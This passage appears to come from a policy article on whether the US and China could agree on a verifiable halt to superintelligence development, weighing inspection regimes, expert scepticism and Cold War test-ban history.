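Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt, but they think that would change if leaders understood the danger. Supporters of their draft argue that governments which shared their fears would accept fairly invasive inspections, spend billions improving them and threaten force against anyone who refused. On this view, frightened governments would find the political will, so the important question is whether the inspections would work.

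Other experts doubt that the two countries are ready for anything like arms control. When asked at a Brookings Institution event in October 2026 whether arms control was a suitable framework for AI at this stage, James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, said "the short answer is no," according to China Daily. He cited a lack of data and differences in how the two sides see the risks. At the same event, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents. Neither was discussing what would happen if both governments became convinced that superintelligence could kill everyone.

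Cold War history gives the sceptics some support. In 1963, months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war, the United States and the Soviet Union still could not agree on inspections for a complete ban on nuclear tests. Washington wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and Moscow would allow no more than three. They settled for a treaty that needed no inspections and left underground tests legal. It took them another 24 years to agree to the permanent inspections at Votkinsk and Magna.

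Supporters of a halt could reply that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a government could hope to benefit from a secret nuclear advantage, but would gain nothing from secretly building an AI that would kill its own people too. This is a good argument if both governments believe that nobody can control superintelligence. But if either thinks it could control superintelligence and the other couldn't, greater fear could make it more eager to cheat. Each government would also have to judge what the other really believed.

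In September 2026, both governments treated warnings about the danger of superintelligence as a trick to help the other side. Distrust can therefore prevent a shared fear of superintelligence as well as persist alongside one. Modest chip declarations might be worth negotiating before either government is convinced of the danger, since they would give both sides some practice in checking each other's claims.
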